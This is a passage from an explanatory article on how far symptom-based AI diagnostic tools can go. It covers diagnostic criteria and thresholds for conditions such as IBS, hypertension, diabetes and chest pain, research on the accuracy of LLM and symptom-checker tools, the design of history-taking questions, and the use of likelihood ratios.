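Small changes in the wording of symptom-based criteria can greatly change who qualifies for a diagnosis. GI & Hepatology News' *Rome V criteria capture more people with IBS, but a milder group* describes a study that applied three versions of the Rome criteria for irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) to the same answers from 1,275 people in the UK who said they had it. Of these people, 78% met the Rome III criteria, 59% met Rome IV and 70% met Rome V. The Rome V figure fell to 47% when the researchers interpreted the rule about continuous pain more strictly. In an international comparison, Tornkvist, Palsson and colleagues (2025) found that 10.1% of people met the Rome III criteria for IBS but only 4.1% met Rome IV, mainly because Rome IV required more frequent symptoms.

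A toolmaker should therefore record which version of the Rome criteria a tool uses, and shouldn't treat an unmet criterion as evidence of health. In the UK study, 108 people met Rome IV but not Rome V. Their symptoms averaged 385 on a 500-point severity scale, against 253 for those who met Rome V. A tool that applied Rome V mechanically would rule out IBS in some of the people with the most severe symptoms. Staller, the study's first author, advises doctors to find out why such a patient no longer qualifies rather than automatically withdraw the diagnosis.

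### Diagnoses that depend on a measurement

High blood pressure, or hypertension, is defined by measurement. In the United States the threshold is 130/80 mm Hg, meaning a pressure of at least 130 as the heart beats or at least 80 between beats. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) reports that the categories have not changed since 2017. The *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones, 2025) bases them on the average of at least two careful readings taken on at least two occasions, and recommends confirming the diagnosis with readings outside the clinic. One high reading typed into a chatbot is therefore not enough for a diagnosis, but it is a reason to measure again.

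The threshold is partly a convention, because the risk of heart disease and stroke rises steadily with blood pressure. The guideline describes its categories as a pragmatic reading of that risk and of the benefits of treatment. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a higher threshold. *Hypertension profiles, 2025* (WHO, 2025) counts adults at or above 140/90 and anyone who takes medication for hypertension. An untreated person who averages 134/84 has hypertension by the American definition but not by WHO's, so a tool used in several countries has to specify which definition it applies.

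Most people cannot feel their blood pressure. Sensors in the artery walls adjust the heart and blood vessels without producing sensation, and they gradually adapt to a pressure that stays high. WHO's *Hypertension* lists morning headaches, nosebleeds and buzzing in the ears as possible symptoms but notes that many people with the condition notice none. WHO (2023) estimated that nearly half of people with hypertension did not know they had it.

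Age is more informative than those symptoms. According to Jones, about 71% of Americans aged 60 to 74 have hypertension, including those already on treatment, compared with 9% of women and 20% of men under 30. Given only that an American user is 65, a tool can reasonably treat hypertension as more likely than not. If it assumed that every such user had hypertension, it would be wrong for almost three in ten, and users' descriptions of how they feel would not reliably show which ones.

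Several tests can detect diabetes, each with its own threshold. A doctor can diagnose it from a blood glucose of at least 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) after fasting, or at least 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) two hours after a standard sugary drink. An A1C of at least 6.5% also qualifies. A1C measures the glucose attached to haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, and reflects average blood glucose over two to three months. Diagnosis with these tests normally requires two abnormal results, such as a first A1C of 7.0% and a repeat of 6.8%.

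The remaining route to a diabetes diagnosis uses symptoms. When somebody has the classic thirst, frequent urination and weight loss, a single blood glucose reading of at least 200 mg/dL at any time of day is enough. The history reduces the testing needed, since the same reading in a person without symptoms would require further tests. But it can't replace the reading, which confirms the cause of the symptoms and guides treatment.

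Diabetes is often silent because its symptoms begin at a higher glucose level than the threshold for diagnosis. The kidneys normally return glucose to the blood, but above roughly 180 mg/dL they can't return all of it. The surplus passes into the urine and draws water with it, which causes frequent urination and then thirst. A person with a fasting level of 140 is over the diagnostic threshold of 126 and may notice nothing for years. The International Diabetes Federation's *Over 250 million people worldwide unaware they have diabetes* (2025) estimates that 252 million of the 589 million adults with diabetes, or 43%, don't know they have it. That figure will include some people who have symptoms but blame them on something else. Many already have complications by the time they are diagnosed.

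Even with good reason to suspect diabetes, an AI should leave the type open. According to *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, doctors may at first misdiagnose up to 40% of adults with new type 1 diabetes, often as type 2. The difference matters because people with type 1 usually stop producing insulin. Younger age, low body weight and unintended weight loss make type 1 more likely, but the main test is for antibodies in the blood.

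A diagnosis of chronic kidney disease requires an abnormality that has lasted at least three months. The usual evidence is either a blood test showing an estimated filtration rate below 60 millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size (90 or more is normal), or a urine test showing at least 30 milligrams of the protein albumin per gram of creatinine. Healthy kidneys have so much spare capacity that a person can lose half their kidney function without feeling ill. By the time tiredness, itching or swollen ankles appear, the disease is usually advanced, and each symptom has many causes that are more common.

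Anaemia is a haemoglobin level that is too low, which WHO defines as below 130 grams per litre for men and below 120 for women who are not pregnant. If the level falls slowly, the heart pumps more blood and the red cells release their oxygen more readily, so people can adapt to a loss that would make them faint if it happened in a day. Tiredness, breathlessness, heavy periods or a diet low in iron may suggest anaemia. After a blood count confirms it, doctors still have to find the cause, which in an older man may be a bleeding tumour in the bowel.

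People with hypothyroidism usually have a high TSH and a low T4, because the pituitary gland releases more TSH when the thyroid underperforms. Laboratories set their own normal ranges, but the upper limit for TSH is commonly around 4 milliunits per litre. Doctors call a high TSH with a normal T4 "subclinical" hypothyroidism. Many people with it feel well, and those who feel tired may be tired for other reasons, so no set of symptoms could identify it.

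Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting narrowing of the airways, often caused by smoking. The test for it is spirometry, in which the patient breathes in fully and blows into a tube as hard and as long as possible. Doctors diagnose COPD when someone has suitable symptoms or exposures and, after taking a medicine that opens the airways, blows out less than 70% of the exhaled air in the first second. A long-term smoker with breathlessness, a daily cough and phlegm is a strong candidate for the diagnosis. But heart failure and asthma can cause very similar symptoms, and people whose lungs decline slowly may stop taking the stairs and never think of themselves as breathless.

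Better questions about symptoms can't help these tools detect disease that causes none. People open a symptom checker because something bothers them, so those who feel well are mostly absent from both its users and the studies that measure its accuracy. The Fitbit study's accuracy figures, for example, describe people who had a symptom to discuss. Makers can, however, design the tools to ask about age, smoking, pregnancy, family history and past results, and to use the answers to recommend screening, such as a blood pressure check or a blood test, without first making a diagnosis.

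### Diagnoses that depend on an image, an organism or tissue

Some diagnoses name something inside the body, such as a broken bone, a species of bacterium or malignant cells. The symptoms are a reaction to it, and other causes can produce the same symptoms.

A fracture and a bad sprain both cause pain, swelling and difficulty bearing weight. A crooked limb or protruding bone leaves little doubt, but most injuries are less obvious. The Ottawa ankle rules, the best-known rules for deciding who needs an ankle X-ray, require someone to press on particular points of bone and check whether the patient can take four steps. Even an X-ray can miss a break in the small bones of the wrist at first, so doctors may treat the injury as a fracture and repeat the imaging later.

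The category pneumonia falls into depends on whether a tool's maker uses the strict X-ray definition or the looser European one. Under the looser definition, a tool can "diagnose" pneumonia from typed answers, but the diagnosis means less, since most of the breathless Swiss patients did not have pneumonia on X-ray. Choosing criteria because the tool can meet them makes it look more capable but does not make it more informative.

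Diagnosing a streptococcal throat infection requires a throat swab, which is checked for the bacterium by laboratory culture or a rapid test. Four features make the infection more likely: fever, no cough, tender swollen glands at the front of the neck, and swollen or pus-covered tonsils. A patient can report the first two and may be able to check the others by feeling their neck and looking in a mirror. But only a little over half of patients with all four features test positive. A positive swab can also mislead, because some people carry the bacterium harmlessly while a virus causes their sore throat.

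COVID-19 and influenza are infections with different viruses, but the immune response to both includes fever, aches, cough and exhaustion. Struyf, Deeks and colleagues (2022) pooled 42 studies for a Cochrane review of COVID-19 symptoms. About 62% of people with COVID-19 had a cough, but so did about 55% of those without it, so a cough barely helps to distinguish the two groups. Loss of smell or taste was much better evidence, occurring in about 39% of people with COVID-19 and 8% of people without. Its absence was only weak evidence against COVID-19, because most people with the infection could still smell and taste.

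The review's studies predate the Omicron variants, which affect smell less often. They also compared COVID-19 with other illnesses circulating at a time when there was very little influenza. The results therefore can't show how well symptoms distinguish COVID-19 from influenza in an ordinary winter, and the symptoms overlap enough that there is no reason to expect them to do it well. A positive rapid swab test can identify the infection within minutes, but a negative one can miss it.

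When influenza is spreading widely, doctors diagnose it without a swab, and an AI tool can reasonably do the same. This presumptive diagnosis works because the advice for a healthy adult with a mild case hardly depends on which virus is responsible. For someone who is old or pregnant or has a weak immune system, the choice of antiviral drug may depend on the virus, and when it does, a presumptive diagnosis is not enough.

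Coeliac disease can cause diarrhoea, bloating, weight loss or tiredness, or almost no symptoms. *Atopy and Other Sensitivities in Non-Celiac Wheat Sensitivity*, a study of people who react to wheat without having coeliac disease, describes the usual evidence: antibodies in the blood, samples from the lining of the small bowel, and genetic typing. Some guidelines accept a very high antibody level without a tissue sample, particularly in children. Feeling better after giving up bread does not establish the disease, because people with IBS or wheat sensitivity may also improve. The antibodies fade and the bowel heals when a patient stops eating gluten, so an AI tool that suggests a gluten-free diet before testing can cause the tests to miss the disease.

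Diagnosing cancer usually requires a pathologist to examine tissue under a microscope, although blood or bone marrow can be enough for leukaemia, and scans for some liver tumours. Symptoms are reasons to investigate. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, based its advice on urgent referral largely on symptoms that carry about a 3% chance of cancer. An AI tool can likewise recommend prompt tests for someone with blood in the stool or a new breast lump without ranking cancer as the most likely cause. It can't rule cancer out from symptoms alone, because many early cancers cause none.

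### Diagnoses that depend on a bedside examination

For some other common conditions, the missing evidence is cheap and takes a few minutes to obtain, but the patient can't obtain it alone.

Symptoms are unusually weak evidence of acute middle-ear infection. Under American paediatric guidelines, doctors should not diagnose it unless there is fluid behind the eardrum, and the chief sign is a bulging eardrum. A small child who cries and pulls at one ear may have an infection, but may also be teething or have a sore throat. The main sign that a patient or parent can report is fluid running from the ear, provided that it does not come from an infection of the outer canal. An ordinary video call doesn't show the eardrum, which helps to explain why the diagnosis of ear disease did so badly in the Mayo Clinic's video comparison.

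The patient's account is much more helpful in positional vertigo, which occurs when tiny crystals come loose in the inner ear and drift into one of the canals that sense rotation. Patients typically feel the room spin for less than a minute after rolling over in bed or looking up. To confirm the diagnosis, a clinician turns the patient's head to one side, lays them back quickly with the head hanging slightly, and watches their eyes. In the most common form, the eyes begin to beat upwards and twist after a short delay, then settle within a minute. The direction of this movement, which patients can't see for themselves, shows which canal is involved. The clinician needs to know this to choose the head movements that guide the crystals out, so the examination matters even when the history makes the diagnosis nearly certain.

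People often find a groin hernia themselves, as a soft lump that appears when they stand or cough and disappears when they lie down. A hernia is the most likely explanation when the description is this clear. A clinician still has to feel whether the lump swells with a cough and whether it slides back, because an enlarged lymph gland or a swollen vein can also cause a lump there. An ultrasound can help if the examination leaves doubt. Some hernias cause only an ache, without a lump that the patient has noticed.

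Doctors identify many skin conditions, including eczema, psoriasis and shingles, mainly by looking, and a verbal description is a poor substitute. "A red, itchy, scaly patch" could be eczema, psoriasis or ringworm, and steroid cream can help the first two but make ringworm spread. The location and course of a rash can help distinguish these conditions. Itching in the creases of the elbows since childhood suggests eczema, and a painful band of blisters on one side of the chest suggests shingles. Photographs can supply part of the missing evidence, but determining whether a suspicious mole is melanoma requires a tissue sample, even after a doctor has examined it by eye.

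### What a tool can justify for each condition

The table sorts 17 conditions this way. Its last column gives the strongest statement justified when a user's history is typical and detailed, and weaker histories justify less. No entry rules out a condition, because the criteria don't allow that without the deciding finding. The table omits heart attack, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and other emergencies because they need different rules.

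| Condition | What symptoms can suggest it | The finding that decides | Strongest statement a symptom-only tool can justify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migraine | Repeated one-sided, throbbing headaches with nausea | Five typical attacks, with no better explanation after history and examination | "Your attacks fit the criteria for migraine, if an examination finds no other cause." |
| Major depression | Two weeks of low mood or lost interest, with other symptoms | Five of nine symptoms, with mania, substances and medical causes excluded | "Your answers reach the threshold for depression. A clinician should check for other causes." |
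| Irritable bowel syndrome | Recurrent abdominal pain with changed bowel habits | The symptom pattern, no alarm features, and a few normal tests | "IBS is likely, but you still need tests for coeliac disease and inflammation." |
| High blood pressure | Usually nothing | Repeated readings averaging 130/80 or more (US) or 140/90 or more (WHO) | "It is common at your age. Only readings can show whether you have it." |
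| Diabetes | Thirst, frequent urination, weight loss; often nothing | Blood glucose or A1C above the threshold | "These symptoms are typical of diabetes. Have your glucose measured promptly." |
| Chronic kidney disease | Usually nothing until late | Low filtration rate or albumin in the urine for three months | "Your other conditions put you at risk. Ask for blood and urine tests." |
| Anaemia | Tiredness, breathlessness, heavy periods | Haemoglobin below the threshold | "Anaemia could explain this. A blood count would show it." |
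| Hypothyroidism | Tiredness, weight gain, feeling cold, constipation | TSH and T4 | "Your thyroid is one possible cause and is worth testing." |
| COPD | Breathlessness, cough and phlegm in a smoker | Spirometry | "COPD is a strong possibility. You need a breathing test." |
| Pneumonia | Cough, fever, breathlessness | New shadow on a chest X-ray | "Pneumonia is possible, and someone should examine you." |
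| Streptococcal sore throat | Sore throat and fever without a cough | Throat swab | "This could be a streptococcal infection. A swab would help to decide." |
| COVID-19 or influenza | Fever, aches, cough; loss of smell favours COVID-19 | Test for the virus | "You probably have a viral infection. Symptoms can't show which one." |
| Coeliac disease | Diarrhoea, bloating, weight loss, tiredness | Antibodies, usually with a tissue sample | "Ask for a coeliac test, and keep eating gluten until then." |
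| Bowel cancer | Blood in the stool, a lasting change in bowel habits | Tissue sample | "Most people with these symptoms don't have cancer, but you need tests to find out." |
| Middle-ear infection | Ear pain, fever, a child pulling at the ear | A bulging eardrum, or discharge from the middle ear | "An ear infection is possible. Someone needs to look at the eardrum." |
| Positional vertigo | Brief spinning on rolling over in bed | Typical eye movements when a clinician tilts the head back | "This is probably positional vertigo. A simple test can confirm it and guide treatment." |
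| Groin hernia | A lump that appears on standing and disappears on lying down | Examination, sometimes ultrasound | "This is probably a hernia. A clinician should feel the lump." |

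## Taking the history: what is lost between patient and tool

A doctor who takes a poor history can still correct it later. An examination may reveal a swollen ankle that the patient forgot to mention, or a blood test may show anaemia that no question had brought up. A symptom-only tool has no examination or test results to fill these gaps, and it ranks possible diagnoses as if the patient's account were complete.

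How quickly a symptom began is one of the easiest details to lose. "I've had a terrible headache since Friday" could describe a migraine that built up over an afternoon or a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), in which the pain usually peaks within seconds or minutes. Patients also forget to mention medicines, especially ones they have taken for years or bought without a prescription. ACE inhibitors, which are common blood pressure tablets, can cause a dry cough that starts weeks or months after the first dose, so the patient has little reason to connect the two.

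Patients may leave out symptoms that seem irrelevant to them. Someone with swollen finger joints may not mention a scaly patch on the scalp, although together they suggest psoriatic arthritis. Patients may also leave out visible signs because they don't know what they mean. Few breathless people would report fluid in their legs, but many could press a thumb into their shin and say whether it leaves a dent. A tool can collect these details only if it asks for them in words the patient can act on.

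People may also tell software less than they would tell a doctor. In an experiment by Reis and colleagues, described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 participants wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a physician would read them. Reports for the chatbot averaged 229 characters, against 256 for the physician. That difference of about five words might not matter by itself, but a language model validated by physicians also rated the chatbot reports less suitable for judging urgency. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

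### The same cases with and without a lay person in between

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) measured how much accuracy is lost when a lay person has to pass the facts to a language model. Three doctors wrote ten cases, including one about a student who develops a severe headache, and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the reference standard. When given the full text of each case, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average.

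Next, 1,298 UK adults played the patients. Each read a case that mixed the important symptoms with details about work, habits and past health, then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of the three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

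Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. Participants chose the right level of care in about 43% of cases overall, with no reliable difference between the groups.

The transcripts suggest that what participants failed to type accounts for only part of the drop. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. A better history might have prevented this first fall, from about 95% to about 70%. The larger fall, to below 35%, happened after the conversation, when participants wrote down their answers. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers explain that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

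Participants also had to choose among suggestions that were mostly wrong. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than at random. One correct condition was enough to count as a success, but participants listed only 1.33 on average, which gave them few chances.

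Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see how the histories went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the model's reply. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

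GPT-4o advised one participant with the headache case to lie down in a dark room and another to seek emergency care. Both had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues regard this as inconsistency in the model, and the shared symptoms were alarming enough on their own. Still, a doctor would have asked both patients how quickly the headache began.

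The trial has two main weaknesses as a guide to current tools. Its participants were acting, so they felt no pain or worry and could not search their memories for anything the case text left out. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions or give clearer explanations. Replacing the participants with software is not a good way to find out, because when the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its scores on individual cases were unrelated to those of real people.

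### Letting the tool lead the interview

If patients don't know what to mention, the tool can ask them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for missing details as it works towards an answer. People who tried early versions valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a blinded comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this chatbot and an ordinary version of Gemini, and rated the new chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to them. However, people can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis, and the comparison did not measure accuracy.

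Breda and colleagues enrolled about 40,000 Fitbit users, and roughly a third completed a conversation with the researchers' agent, SymptomAI. Two of its five versions adapted the design by Sayres and colleagues. Four of the versions led the interview, and these were instructed to ask no more than two questions at a time and to finish with five possible diagnoses.

All four of these versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by an average of about 28%. The paper does not specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points, so the user-led version's accuracy could have been roughly 59% if it is relative or 47% if it is in points. Some of the gain may also come from the answer format, because the user-led version could list any number of conditions, and a shorter list is less likely to include the right one.

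Across all five versions, the list contained the reported diagnosis in 72.6% of the 1,228 cases that had one, and ranked it first in 43.2%. A language model scored the matches and sometimes accepted ones that physicians had rejected, so the true figures may be a little lower. The researchers also collected written symptom surveys from 1,509 already diagnosed members of a general US panel and ran the agent on their answers. The table compares the two groups.

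| Type of condition | Fitbit cases | Fitbit top-1 | Fitbit top-5 | Panel cases | Panel top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 77 | 53.3% | 89.6% | 99 | 76.8% |
| Urinary and reproductive | 57 | 57.9% | 86.0% | 113 | 75.2% |
| Brain and nerves | 238 | 46.6% | 76.5% | 197 | 74.6% |
| Bones, joints and muscles | 248 | 40.3% | 72.6% | 237 | 78.5% |
| Lungs and airways | 153 | 44.4% | 71.2% | 258 | 83.7% |
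| Digestive | 87 | 35.6% | 60.9% | 230 | 68.3% |
| Hormones, metabolism and kidneys | 75 | 29.3% | 60.0% | 27 | 81.5% |

Among the Fitbit users, the agent did best in mental health and worst with digestive and hormonal conditions, as expected from the diagnostic criteria. The panel results fit this pattern less well. The agent did much better there with hormonal and metabolic conditions, though there were only 27 such cases, and its results in mental health were unremarkable. Digestive conditions were the only type near the bottom in both groups.

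The wording of a case seems to matter more than its length. Gemini's top-5 accuracy was 91.5% on 50 standard test cases that averaged 78 words, while the Fitbit conversations averaged 748. The test cases may have been easier, but their writers had already chosen which details to include. Breda and colleagues later gave the finished transcripts to newer Gemini models, and accuracy rose only slightly. This could be because the transcripts often lacked the decisive information, although wrong reference diagnoses would have the same effect. The researchers could not test whether a newer model would have asked better questions.

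### How far to trust the comparison with doctors

For each of 517 conversations, two of three family physicians each listed five possible diagnoses from the transcript, with the agent's own list blacked out and without looking anything up. The third ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them. According to Breda and colleagues, the agent's list came first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The third physician saw the participant's reported diagnosis only after ranking the lists, and then marked where it appeared in each. The agent's lead of about 2.6 to 1 over the physicians comes from these marks.

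The researchers also asked the physicians which questions they would have added, but nobody could ask the patient those questions. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, because the agent also did better on conversations that physicians judged to contain enough information. That only partly answers the objection, because a transcript can look complete to a reader who can't know what the patient left out. A fairer test would let the doctor and the tool each question the patient. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes a study in a working primary care clinic of AMIE, another Google system, which interviews patients itself.

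The sample also overstates how informative the interviews were, because before choosing the 517 conversations, the researchers used a language model to remove those that contained too little for any medical assessment. A symptom checker will have to handle those conversations too.

The study's weakest part is its reference standard, the diagnoses that 9% of participants reported. Nobody checked them against medical records. Some participants had received their diagnosis before they spoke to the agent, so they could draw on what a doctor had told them when describing their illness. Others saw the agent's list first and may have taken it to their appointment. Both would make the agent look more accurate, while misremembered or mistaken diagnoses would make it look less accurate. Participants who reported a diagnosis were similar to the rest in age and weight, but this does not show the agent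 was equally accurate for people who never saw a doctor.

Breda and colleagues also compared the agent's diagnoses with more than 500,000 days of data from the participants' Fitbits. They treated the first diagnosis on each list as correct, which let them include all 13,917 participants. Among the 1,546 people the agent diagnosed with a respiratory infection, heart rate, sleep and other measures shifted in the days before the conversation. The agent had worked only from what people told it, so the shifts are independent evidence that many of these people were physically ill.

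These associations don't show that the individual diagnoses were right. When a reported diagnosis was available, the agent's first choice matched it less than half the time. A broad group such as "respiratory infection" can be associated with a raised heart rate despite many of these errors, because influenza and COVID-19 both raise it. The paper also reports a strong association for influenza alone, but the comparison was with all the other participants, most of whom had no infection. That association therefore doesn't show that the agent could distinguish influenza from similar illnesses.

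### A conversation that began with one word

One of the Fitbit conversations that physicians rated as poor began with the word "Fatigue". The agent replied with four sets of questions, about duration, pattern, severity and other symptoms. The participant answered "Headache", and the agent sent a batch of questions about the headache. The participant eventually said that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The agent ended with a general list of causes, including anaemia, thyroid disorders, diabetes, heart disease, depression and lack of sleep, and recommended seeing a professional for an examination and blood tests. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland.

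That advice was sound, but the list (poor sleep, a recent infection, depression, anaemia and thyroid disease) would have suited almost any tired person. The table shows how five better questions could have narrowed it. The duration comes from the real conversation, and the other answers are invented.

| What the tool asks about | What the patient reports | Effect on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
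| When the fatigue began, and how quickly | Gradually, about a year ago | A recent infection becomes unlikely. |
| All medicines, including those bought without a prescription | Ibuprofen for headaches on most days | The painkiller may be causing the headaches. Anaemia moves up, because ibuprofen can make the gut bleed slowly. |
| Changes that may seem unrelated, such as weight, bowels, skin or feeling cold | Weight gain, constipation, always cold | An underactive thyroid moves to the top. |
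| Sleep and mood | Nine hours a night, no snoring, still enjoys things | Poor sleep and depression move down but stay on the list. |
| Illnesses in close relatives | Mother takes thyroid tablets | Hashimoto's disease becomes the likeliest cause of an underactive thyroid. |

The question about unrelated changes is the most useful, because few people who complain of tiredness would think to mention constipation. Without the question about medicines, the agent might have tried to explain two separate symptoms with one disease. Real answers are rarely this neat, since many people with Hashimoto's disease would report only tiredness. Even among people who are tired, cold and constipated, many have a normal thyroid.

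### Designing the questions

A tool should ask only one or two things at a time. In the real conversation, the participant answered only a fraction of a long set of questions. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which double-barrelled questions were harder for lay people to answer. Listing examples within a single question can still help. Patients can easily answer "Do you take any medicines?" wrongly, but a question that names inhalers, eye drops, contraceptives and herbal remedies gives them a list to check against. The Würzburg researchers also suggest showing users an example of a good symptom description before they start.

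Tools need to record "no" and "I don't know" as different answers. Two of the versions in the Fitbit study were told to rule out conditions based on symptoms the patient denied, with fever as the example. That is reasonable if the patient has used a thermometer. Otherwise, "no fever" may only mean that they don't feel hot, and the tool could rule out an infection based on a guess. Asking how the patient knows would prevent this.

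A tool should also repeat the history back to the patient before it offers diagnoses. Several of the Fitbit versions wrote a summary, but their instructions put it in the same message as the list of diagnoses, when the patient had little reason to correct it. The Oxford results suggest that the tool should end with a short, prominent conclusion. Sayres and colleagues tried showing the current best answer in a separate column beside the questions, which may also make it harder to miss.

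### What better questions cannot supply

More questions cannot replace blood tests for the tired patient. The next step is to measure thyroid hormones, test for the antibodies that would confirm Hashimoto's disease, and check for anaemia with a blood count.

Asking patients about things they can't observe reliably can do harm. A patient who doesn't know how to check their own pulse may still answer when a tool asks whether it is regular, and the tool will then treat a guess as a finding. The tool should instead leave the item blank and tell the patient that it remains unknown. It should still ask whether anyone has already measured it, because a person who has been tired for a year may well have had a blood test and never mentioned the result.

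## Estimating how far symptoms change a probability

A patient's answer should change the probability of each condition on the tool's list by an amount that depends on the answer's likelihood ratio. In the Swiss study of cough and fever, 46% of the patients with pneumonia were short of breath, compared with 33% of those without it, so breathlessness has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

A ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, as with pus-like phlegm in the Swiss patients. The absence of a finding has its own ratio. Both come from sensitivity and specificity:

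Ratio when the finding is present = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Ratio when the finding is absent = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

For a dull note on tapping the chest, the Swiss counts give 7.5 when it is present and 0.8 when it is absent.

A likelihood ratio can't multiply a probability directly, since three times 50% would be 150%. It multiplies the odds, which are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't:

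Post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The Swiss patients' odds of pneumonia were 127 to 494, or 0.257. Multiplying by the unrounded ratio for breathlessness, 1.37, gives 0.35. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, so 0.35 ÷ 1.35 gives 26%, the share of breathless patients who had pneumonia. Doctors can skip this arithmetic with Fagan's nomogram, a chart from 1975. As *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) explains, the doctor draws a straight line from the pretest probability through the likelihood ratio and reads off the post-test probability.

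### A strong history and a weak one

Urinary tract infection in women is one of the best cases for diagnosis from symptoms. Bent, Nallamothu and colleagues (2002), in *Does This Woman Have an Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection?*, reviewed nine studies that compared women's symptoms with laboratory tests, mostly urine cultures. About half of the women who saw a doctor with at least one urinary symptom had an infection. Single symptoms changed that probability only modestly, with likelihood ratios of 1.5 for pain on urinating, 1.8 for frequent urination and 2.0 for blood in the urine. Vaginal discharge, which suggests a different infection, lowered it, with a ratio of 0.3. But painful and frequent urination without vaginal discharge or irritation had a combined ratio of 24.6, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%.

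Chest pain is much harder to diagnose from symptoms. The main worry is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that includes heart attacks. A review of 58 emergency department studies, *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015), reports that about 10% of patients with acute chest pain have it. Pain that spreads to both arms was among the most suggestive symptoms, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6. In a department where 13% of patients with acute chest pain have the syndrome, this symptom raises the probability to 28%.

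Pleuritic pain, which is sharp and worsens on breathing in, counts against the syndrome. Published estimates of its ratio range from about 0.2 to 0.6. The table uses 0.35.

| History | Pretest probability | Pretest odds | Likelihood ratio | Post-test odds | Post-test probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painful, frequent urination, no vaginal discharge or irritation | 50% | 1.00 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 96% |
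| Chest pain spreading to both arms | 13% | 0.149 | 2.6 | 0.389 | 28% |
| Pleuritic chest pain | 13% | 0.149 | 0.35 | 0.052 | 5% |

Most patients whose pain spreads to both arms therefore don't have the syndrome, while about one in 20 with pleuritic pain do have it. Raising the probability from 13% to 90% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 60. The review concludes that the history and examination can't settle the question, even when combined with a heart tracing.

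Its figures also imply that only about one in ten patients with the syndrome have pain in both arms, because the symptom's specificity is 96% and its likelihood ratio is only 2.6. Not having that pain lowers the probability from 13% to about 12%. Many familiar risk factors also change the probability very little. TheNNT's *Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a table of likelihood ratios, lists 1.4 for diabetes, 1.2 for high blood pressure, 1.1 for tobacco use and 1.0 for a family history of heart disease. Such factors can help to predict who will develop heart disease over decades, but they barely help to identify which emergency department patients with chest pain have the syndrome.

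Symptoms are also poor at ruling out a urinary infection. Bent and colleagues calculated that a woman who has frequent urination but no vaginal symptoms, pain on urinating or back pain has an 18% probability of infection even with a negative urine dipstick, and this was the lowest probability they calculated.

### Why related symptoms cannot be multiplied

The ratios for several answers can be multiplied together only if the answers are independent, meaning that having one symptom makes another no more or less likely, both among people with the condition and among people without it. Suppose fever and chills each have a ratio of 3 for an infection with a pretest probability of 10%. If they were independent, having both would give a ratio of 9 and a probability of 50%. If everyone with a fever also had chills, learning that a patient with a fever has chills would add nothing, and the correct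 probability would be 25%.

One study in the urinary review shows how large this error can get. It included 821 women at a US clinic with symptoms of either a urinary or a vaginal infection, and 12% of them had a urinary infection. The single ratios were 3.2 for painful urination, 10.3 for frequent urination, 12.0 for no vaginal discharge and 6.2 for no vaginal irritation. Their product is about 2,450, which would raise the probability from 12% to 99.7%. The observed probability among women who gave all four answers was 77%, which is where the ratio of 24.6 comes from.

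The four answers overlap because they mostly separate the same two groups, women with urinary complaints and women with vaginal ones. The absence of discharge alone would raise the probability from 12% to 62%, and the other three answers together would then only double the odds.

Bent and colleagues also multiplied the average ratios from all the studies and got 22.6. They took its closeness to 24.6 as a sign that the combined figure was reasonable, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The averages include studies in which the symptoms were much weaker evidence, which happens to offset the double counting.

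A safer method is to measure the combination directly, as the American clinic's data allowed. This becomes impractical as questions are added, because 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. The usual alternative is to fit a statistical formula to data from patients who answered all the questions, so that each answer is weighted only by what it adds to the others. *Toward A Simple Diagnostic Index for Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* (2013) used this method for women who had painful or frequent urination.

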